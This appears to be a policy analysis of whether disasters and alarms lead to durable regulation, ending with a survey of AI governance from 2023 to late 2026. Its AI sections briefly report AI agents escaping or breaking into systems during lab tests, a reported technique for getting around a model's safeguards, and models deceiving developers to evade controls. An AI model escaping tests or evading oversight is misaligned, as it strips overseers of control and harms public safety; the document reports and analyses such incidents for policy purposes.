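Public concern about terrorism has almost disappeared since the September 11 attacks. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) cites Gallup polls in which 46% of Americans named it as the country's top problem the month after the attacks, and under 1% did in August 2026. The organisations created in response still exist. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), created in 2003 as part of the Department of Homeland Security, sent agents to Minnesota and other states in early 2026 for a crackdown on immigration, which had little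 to do with what most Americans were worried about in 2001. An organisation can outlast the alarm that led to its creation because governments find other uses for it, and its survival is then weak evidence of how well it does its original job.

The emergency powers did not last as well as the organisations. An agency continues unless somebody abolishes it, but Congress had set some of the powers to expire unless they were renewed. One was the power to demand business records, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress restricted this power in 2015 and let it lapse in March 2020.

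Covid-19 killed millions of people, far more than all the other events in this section combined, but the international measures that followed are weak. Earlier outbreaks had served as warnings. After SARS in 2003, countries strengthened the International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 brought calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. During Covid, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines, and the international scheme for sharing them fell well short of its aims.

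Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted the text in May 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part. Countries also adopted it without finishing an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and it could not open for signature until the annex was done. It was therefore still not in force a year later, so it fails the second check. Scientists did better than governments, sharing genetic data and developing vaccines remarkably fast. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, considers the world better prepared in some important ways. But more of the improvement is in responding to a pandemic than in preventing one.

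| Measure | Binding? | In force after two years? | Staff and money? | Weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety rules, 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under revision since 2025 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Only through peer pressure | Yes | Yes, from the industry | No |
| Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | Yes, but without penalties | Yes | Through the IAEA | No |
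| IAEA Action Plan, 2011 | No | Yes, as a plan | Through the IAEA | Never bound anyone |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Needs little | Delayed by a few months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, with trade restrictions | Yes | Yes | No, strengthened |
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but its focus has shifted |
| Pandemic treaty, 2025 | Yes, once in force | Failed the one-year check | Through the World Health Organization | Not yet in force |

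The harm an event causes does not predict the policy that follows. The deadliest event on the list led to one of the weakest measures, while Sputnik, which killed nobody, led to two permanent agencies.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers in AI governance have proposed five conditions that make a warning more likely to lead to an international agreement: an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests are reasonably well aligned, and somebody has a workable solution ready. The last condition resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows.

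| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | None |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not when governments signed | Yes | Yes | Largely | After 28 months |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on notification | Yes | Two after five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | None worldwide |
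| Covid-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | A weak one after five years |

Chernobyl fits the list best. The IAEA mattered because the Soviet Union was already a member and because the agency's staff understood reactors and could draft a treaty. During the Cold War, either side might have refused to attend a conference that the other had called. Covid shows that an institution is not enough. The World Health Organization had long experience with epidemics, but the United States and China were arguing about where the virus came from, and governments put their own voters first when vaccines were scarce.

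A clear cause seems less important than the list suggests, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole. A ready solution is not enough on its own. Switzerland drafted an amendment after Fukushima but could not get it adopted.

Aligned interests match the outcomes most closely, but this condition could be circular, because an analyst who knows that countries reached an agreement will naturally conclude that their interests were aligned. The condition is more useful if somebody records each country's position beforehand. That would have been possible in at least two of these cases. DuPont's change of mind was public before the Montreal conference, and American opposition to the Swiss amendment was public before the planned vote, which never took place.

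The table also covers only five events, while five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations. Almost any list of sensible conditions would fit so few events, especially a list written with them in mind. A proper test would need events that played no part in forming the list, such as acid rain, the 1973 oil shock or the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

The conditions also apply only to agreements between countries. Three Mile Island met few of them but changed American regulation for decades, and Germany closed its reactors without other countries' consent. Domestic reform needs fewer parties to agree, but it cannot deal with a danger from abroad.

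### Mass shootings and the party in power

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without the disaster. American gun laws allow a better test, because mass shootings happen at unpredictable times in some states and not others. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. It compares what legislatures did before and after a mass shooting with what they did over the same period in states that had not had one. It counts shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of whom had no family or romantic tie to the attacker, and that had no connection with gangs or other crime.

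A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills over the following year in the state where it happened, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death in the shooting raised the number of bills by about 2.3%. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, so legislators were not responding to the total number of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

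News coverage seems to have been part of the reason for the increase in bills after shootings. An hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the coverage from that of the deaths.

Most of the extra bills probably did not become law. About one gun bill in six was enacted over the whole period (3,199 out of 20,409). If the extra bills passed at that rate, there would be fewer than one additional law for every two shootings.

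The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. Under Democratic legislatures there was no significant change in either direction. Overall, there was no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. Republican legislators often argued that armed teachers or bystanders could stop an attacker, so they saw looser laws as a remedy for the shootings. Supporters of gun rights were also better organised, which fits Birkland's finding that an event matters most where a group is ready to use it.

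These results have some weak points. The people hired to classify the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, and the analysis of loosening and tightening covered only 37% of laws. The comparison between states also misses any nationwide response to a shooting. After shootings that killed ten or more people, laws that tightened restrictions increased significantly under both parties, although that result comes from only 11 cases.

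Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland in February 2018. Its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 within a month, and allowed teachers to carry guns in schools the following year. Christopher Poliquin, one of the three researchers, later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates to respond to future shootings better informed and with specific policies to promote. By then, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions.

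The study measured which laws passed, not how long they lasted. Still, it shows that a shock does not always lead to stricter rules, because the shootings led to looser ones under Republican legislatures.

### The disasters nobody remembers

Chernobyl and the ozone hole come up often in discussions of warning shots partly because treaties followed them. Disasters that changed nothing are less likely to be cited, so anyone who generalizes from the famous cases will overestimate how often disasters lead to reform.

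An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 20 out of 100 serious disasters lead to lasting reform, and that people remember 90% of those but only 25% of the other 80. They will remember 18 disasters with reform and 20 without, and conclude that reform follows 47% of the time (18 out of 38) when the true figure is 20%.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by starting from countries instead of famous disasters. It compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with each country's long-term average, then looked at whether the country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more than the others. The relationship was very weak and,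 if anything, slightly negative.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement. Both the badly hit countries and those that had suffered less were improving, as part of an international programme they had all joined in 2005. Someone who looked only at the badly hit countries might therefore have credited the disasters for the better policies that many of them had afterwards.

Individual countries differed widely from the average. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had economic losses several times their usual level, Chile after an earthquake in 2010 and Japan after the 2011 tsunami. But Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, and Japan reported none.

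Japan's score of zero also shows the limits of the data. Governments rated their own progress on a scale from one to five, and the ratings covered policy on natural hazards in general. The score does not reflect Japan's replacement of its nuclear regulator in 2012, which was a major reform. The study also counted any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, and most events of that size never become focusing events. It is good evidence that disasters do not improve policy on average, but much weaker evidence about the rare disaster that dominates the news for months.

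People similarly overestimate how long government programmes last. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told a Niskanen Center podcast that when people say a programme goes on for ever once Washington starts it, they are thinking of the ones that survived, such as Social Security, and overlooking those that failed.

### Why reforms erode

In the podcast, Patashnik, who has spent much of his career studying what happens to laws after they pass, cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on federal programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended, including about a 1% chance of being ended. If those chances are the same every year, about 90% of programmes survive their first decade (0.99¹⁰), but only 60–66% do so unchanged (0.95¹⁰ to 0.96¹⁰).

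By the same calculation, at least 90% of programmes would reach their second anniversary unchanged. The two-year check is therefore a fairly low bar for an American programme. However, these figures cover programmes of all kinds, and those that began in a crisis may be more fragile.

Repeals follow a similar pattern. Patashnik's Washington Monthly review *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead of 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012. The study found that a major law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after it passes and then falls sharply. A law passed with votes from only one party is more likely to be repealed than one passed with the same number of votes from both. But support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a law will last. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand medical insurance for older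 Americans, then repealed the law about a year later, after opponents had falsely claimed that everyone insured would have to pay the maximum charge.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, use the Dodd-Frank Act to explain why reforms made after a disaster are vulnerable. Congress passed the law in 2010, after the financial collapse of 2008. The benefits of a safer financial system are spread over the whole population and may take years to appear, while the costs fall on banks, which notice them at once. Because the law was a response to a crisis, opponents can also more easily argue that it is no longer needed once markets have recovered.

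The act left most of the details for regulators to decide, which gave the banks a second chance to influence the rules. In the first quarter of 2011 alone, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the act. By September 2013, 280 deadlines for new rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61% of them. Republicans in Congress refused to increase the regulators' budgets by much, and few voters notice when a law is weakened this way. In 2018 Congress relaxed some of the banking rules, with the support of some Democrats.

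The Dodd-Frank Act did create a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot cut it in the annual budget. That protected the bureau for years, but in 2025 Congress reduced the maximum it could receive by almost half. The act was 15 years old by then, so a reform can still be weakened more than a decade after it passes.

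Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* argues, according to the publisher's summary, that lasting reforms destroy the existing arrangements around a policy and change the politics of the subject, which takes more than good drafting. One of his examples is airline deregulation in 1978. Congress abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition, and the airlines then had to reorganise, merge or go bankrupt. Within a few years, hardly any airline could have gone back to the old system.

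This helps explain some of the earlier cases. Once DuPont had invested in substitutes for CFCs, it stood to lose if other companies could keep selling CFCs. German power companies began dismantling their reactors, so a later government that wanted nuclear power back would have to build new ones. Pandemic prevention has no comparable defenders. Patashnik told the podcast that it is much harder to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a great deal of good, because people cannot see the illnesses they avoided.

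Another explanation is that policies last mainly because people stop thinking about them. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on American state referendums, finds no evidence that policies build their own support over time. Interest in an issue is unusually high when it reaches the ballot and then drops, and the voters' decision stays in place because few people care enough to reopen it. If this is right, the loss of attention that Downs described can protect a reform that has already been adopted, as well as end the pressure for a new one. The Department of Homeland Security can continue without 46% of Americans worrying about terrorism, but the Swiss amendment still had to be adopted in 2015, and governments were not worried enough about reactors to adopt it.

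The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of measures. A referendum often settles a question in a single day, and opponents of the result then have to start a new campaign to reverse it. Dodd-Frank needed hundreds of further decisions after the public had lost interest, and the banks could contest each one.

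## What governments did after AI alarms, and what survived

Governments have been responding to alarms about AI since early 2023, so their oldest measures have had time to lapse, while the newest are only weeks old. Officials had often begun work on a measure, or already had the legal power to take it, before the alarm that people now credit for it.

### The wave of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people saw for themselves what a language model could do. Two public warnings followed, although this was a product launch and not an accident. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global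 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, but no leading laboratory paused training.

Italy was the first government to act, and its concern was privacy. At the end of March 2023, days after a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority could move quickly because European privacy law already gave it the power to issue such an order.

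US President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven months after the open letter. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The reporting requirement was new, but some of the groundwork was older than ChatGPT. Congress had told the standards agency NIST in 2020 to write guidance on AI risk.

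President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted just under 15 months, long enough to meet the one-year test for durability but not the two-year test. Trump signed his own order that week, and the Action Plan that followed in July 2025 listed over 100 directives aimed at American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. The reversal came from a change of party in the presidency, not from an accident or discovery, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

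Two days after Biden signed his order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm and promised to cooperate. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the joint statement.

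The institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the time of the Bletchley summit have lasted better than the declaration. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and was still testing leading models in 2026. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It could survive the revocation of Biden's order because the order never mentioned it, as the newsletter Transformer said in a correction in November 2024, although the order gave NIST much of the institute's work.

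CAISI has survived with less influence. In June 2026 Trump split the testing of new models among several national security bodies and did not give CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Both institutes have staff and money, but neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so they fail the first check.

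The European Union's AI Act, already in draft when ChatGPT appeared, is the strongest example of a policy from this wave that lasted. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which require companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, more than a year after the EU adopted the Act, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Under a strict reading of the checks, the rules would fail after one year and pass after two.

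### California's two attempts

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue violators. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

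Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a weaker bill from Wiener, SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. It took effect in January 2026 and passed the one-year check in September.

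SB 53 became law 30 months after the open letter, with no new disaster in between. Wiener kept a proposal alive after most of the public had stopped thinking about it, much as earthquake scientists did between earthquakes. He also had to give up the parts that would have cost companies the most.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires leading laboratories to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations.

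The federal government has threatened both states' laws. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *معركة الذكاء الاصطناعي في واشنطن* describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which Trump threatened to sue states that regulate AI. A Senate proposal to freeze such laws for years had already failed. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, a legal analysis written after the 2026 midterms, predicts that Congress will be far less likely to override state laws once Democrats control it, though the courts could still do so.

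### Incidents with identifiable victims

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, which a magician made with AI software.

On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need people's consent before using one. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls the previous November and only had to interpret an existing law, so the fake Biden calls sped up work that had already begun. The FCC later fined the consultant $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

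There is no sign that the FCC has withdrawn the ruling, which makes it one of the few binding AI measures to have passed the two-year check. But it became somewhat weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided, in a case about fax advertisements, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

The calls also fed a wider fear that AI would disrupt elections. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues that AI did not disrupt the 2024 or 2026 elections, partly because voters were discerning about what they read. The institute generally favours light regulation, so this conclusion suits it, but nobody has shown that AI disinformation decided either election. The FCC's narrow rule was still useful because it dealt with something that had happened.

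The deaths of two teenagers led to a different kind of law. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, took his own life. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, compares the politics of protecting children from chatbots to the 1990s campaigns against tobacco companies.

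California's legislature took up SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, three months after the Florida lawsuit, and Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might think it is, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. They must also remind children every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had passed a shorter law on companion chatbots that spring. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and its two-year check falls in October 2027.

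Although grieving parents had testified, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm and similar behaviour. Newsom feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company in a private letter that it would need permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it offered only to trusted organisations. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

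Officials had apparently heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The restriction is the clearest case so far of a government acting without an accident or any demand from the press or the public. The department used its existing powers over exports. A week before the release, Trump had signed an order asking companies to show new models to the government 30 days before launch.

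Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. It said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found only minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for AI Safety reasonably pointed out that Anthropic itself thought the unguarded version too dangerous for general release, so a reliable way around the guards would be a real security problem. Who is right depends on how reliable the technique was, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check.

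The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. They also report that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request.

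The restriction fails the one-year check. Its effect on other companies may last longer, because developers now know that the government can interrupt a launch without passing a law. But this depends on what the current administration wants, and a company that disagrees has no settled way to appeal.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. The bill calls dissolution the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's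 *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

It is unclear whether the September alarm had anything to do with the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, before he resigned. A Common Dreams article, apparently published at the end of the week he resigned, already describes the bill as proposed earlier that month. Sanders and Casar most likely announced their plan before the alarm and published the full text after it. Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to the summer's escapes.

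In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel unveiled a similar bill in the week Coxon resigned, so he is very unlikely to have written it in response to the resignation. It defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Neither bill has become law. Bills from backbench MPs rarely pass without the government's help, and the American bill will lapse in January.

Less sweeping proposals were ready too. In June, before the break-ins became public, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of the leading developers. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders in September to ask for faster action on pending oversight bills, citing the escapes as the reason. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows,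 except that Congress passed none of the bills.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company: systems that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those systems, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

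The Accord organises risk management much as banks and other large companies have long done. It also repeats parts of the promises made in July 2023, when seven AI companies, including four of the Accord's six signatories, told the Biden White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. But the recent break-ins seem to have influenced the wording, since the signatories promise to stop their models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.

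The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing. Each company can therefore choose who checks it and how. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a change of direction, because in June the president had wanted the government itself to examine new models before release.

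On 3 December, after a meeting at the White House, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they will put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that day to review their compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to learn what the auditor found, because none of the announced commitments requires a company to publish the results.

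AI companies have discussed auditing each other, which would make the Accord more like the nuclear industry's inspection body. But they still have no equivalent of the government regulator that backed that body.

In October Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February.

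The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September as well, and Trump and President Xi Jinping later agreed that some safeguards were necessary, but they have not published any rules. The dialogue is hard to attribute to the alarm, because the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and leaders plan their meetings long in advance.

### The midterms and the European investigations

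Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Two rival groups with AI industry money had spent heavily on the campaign. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules and gets some funding from Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

The second group had a much higher success rate (85% against 59%), but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that it backed many candidates in safe seats. Where the two groups opposed each other, the one that spent more did not reliably win. In a New York primary in June, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost to an opponent who benefited from $8 million of Leading the Future's spending. Wiener, the author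 of both California bills, won a seat in the House.

It is hard to say how much AI affected the results. In a poll quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. Votes on data centres were much clearer, with voters choosing restrictions or rejecting new projects in 44 of 45 local and state ballots with complete counts. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so they do not represent the whole country. They are still binding decisions by the public, but they concern noise, water and electricity bills more than extinction.

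*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Casar wants the new House majority to make AI a top priority. From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. Passing laws will be harder, because most need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. National Law Review considers bipartisan measures the most likely to pass, such as protecting children online and limiting exports of computer chips, and says comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident". Lawyers who advise companies therefore also expect a decisive event to affect legislation.

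The EU needed no new law to respond to the July break-ins, because the European Commission's power to fine AI companies took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, on a date legislators had set two years earlier. The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal investigations could start that month or be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

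Whether the AI Act covers the break-ins is disputed, because it exempts some research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during a test, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Act could also apply because the escapes may show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The companies can contest both interpretations in court. The Commission may also face diplomatic pressure, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

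It is too early to tell whether any of these autumn measures will last. The Accord already fails the first check because nobody can enforce it. A company could meet every deadline this winter and cut its safety team the following summer. The European investigations could lead to a fine, but a decision may take a long time.

### Do narrow harms bring faster and stricter rules?

The table lists the main official acts since ChatGPT's release. "Already under way" means officials had begun the work, or had the necessary power, before the alarm.

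| Alarm | Official act | Binding or voluntary | Already under way? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | Italian order against ChatGPT | Binding | Yes, under privacy law | Ended after four weeks |
| ChatGPT and the open letters | US executive order, October 2023 | Partly binding | Partly | Revoked in January 2025 |
| ChatGPT and the open letters | Bletchley Declaration and safety institutes | Voluntary | Mostly new | Both institutes renamed, neither can compel companies |
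| ChatGPT and the open letters | EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Yes, since 2021 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Warnings of catastrophe | California's SB 1047 | Would have been binding | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | California's SB 53 | Binding | Yes, built on SB 1047 | In force |
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC ruling on AI voices | Binding | Yes | No known repeal |
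| Deaths linked to chatbots | California's SB 243 | Binding | No | In force |
| Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | US export restriction, June 2026 | Binding | Yes, under export law | Lifted after 18 days |
| Break-ins of July 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Would be binding | Unclear | Not passed |
| Summer's incidents and warnings | Sobel bill | Would be binding | Unclear | Not passed |
| Break-ins of July 2026 | EU requests for information | Binding | Yes, under the AI Act | Formal investigations expected |
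| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary | Partly | First deadline on 31 December |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue | Voluntary | Yes, talks in 2024 | No published rules |

Narrow harms appear to bring faster rules. The FCC responded to the fake Biden robocalls in 18 days, and California enacted a law about a year after the first chatbot lawsuit. The 2023 warnings of catastrophe led to an executive order after seven months and to SB 53 after 30 months.

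The American government restricted Fable 5 within three days of its release, when the danger was still hypothetical. The FCC, the Commerce Department and Italy's privacy authority all had an existing legal power, and that mattered more to their speed than whether anyone had been harmed. An identifiable victim may still make officials more willing to use such a power.

California is a fairer comparison because the same legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of harm in the same months, and both required a new law. The chatbot law passed on the first attempt, while SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, took two. Injured people can sue under the chatbot law, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties. This suggests that identifiable victims helped a law pass somewhat faster and made it somewhat stricter. But California is only one state, and Newsom vetoed the stricter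 bill on each subject.

Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic AI risk, but in May 2025 it made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage victims had campaigned for the law, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

These cases probably exaggerate how much having a victim matters, because people remember the narrow harms that led to rules. Early in 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. The case had a clear victim and worldwide coverage, but it led to no comparable AI law. A fair test would start from a list of incidents, as the research on natural disasters did, and count how many changed policy.

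The rules that follow narrow harms also cost less to obey. A ban on fake voices in unwanted calls costs AI developers almost nothing, and a break reminder costs a chatbot company little, but stopping the development of a more powerful model could cost billions. Legislators may therefore be responding to the cost of a rule as much as to the victims, just as governments agreed to report nuclear accidents long before they agreed on how safe a reactor should be. Narrow rules are easier to pass and more likely to be binding, but most of them would not stop a model from escaping a test.

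### Reporting incidents before they make the news

Most of the acts in the table followed something a newspaper, a court or a company had made public. A duty to report incidents would give officials the same information whether or not journalists found it interesting.

Aviation shows how this can work. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US government opened a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses. NASA runs it because the agency cannot punish the people who report. The system is still running 50 years later, and most of the reports it collects would never be news.

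Several AI reporting rules now exist, with different deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Senior House Democrats have asked five leading companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review, but the request is not binding.

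The definition of a reportable incident matters more than whether companies have 48 or 72 hours to report it. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-ins injured nobody and began in tests, so the law may not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report them. This makes the law less useful for early warning, because regulators most need to hear about near misses.

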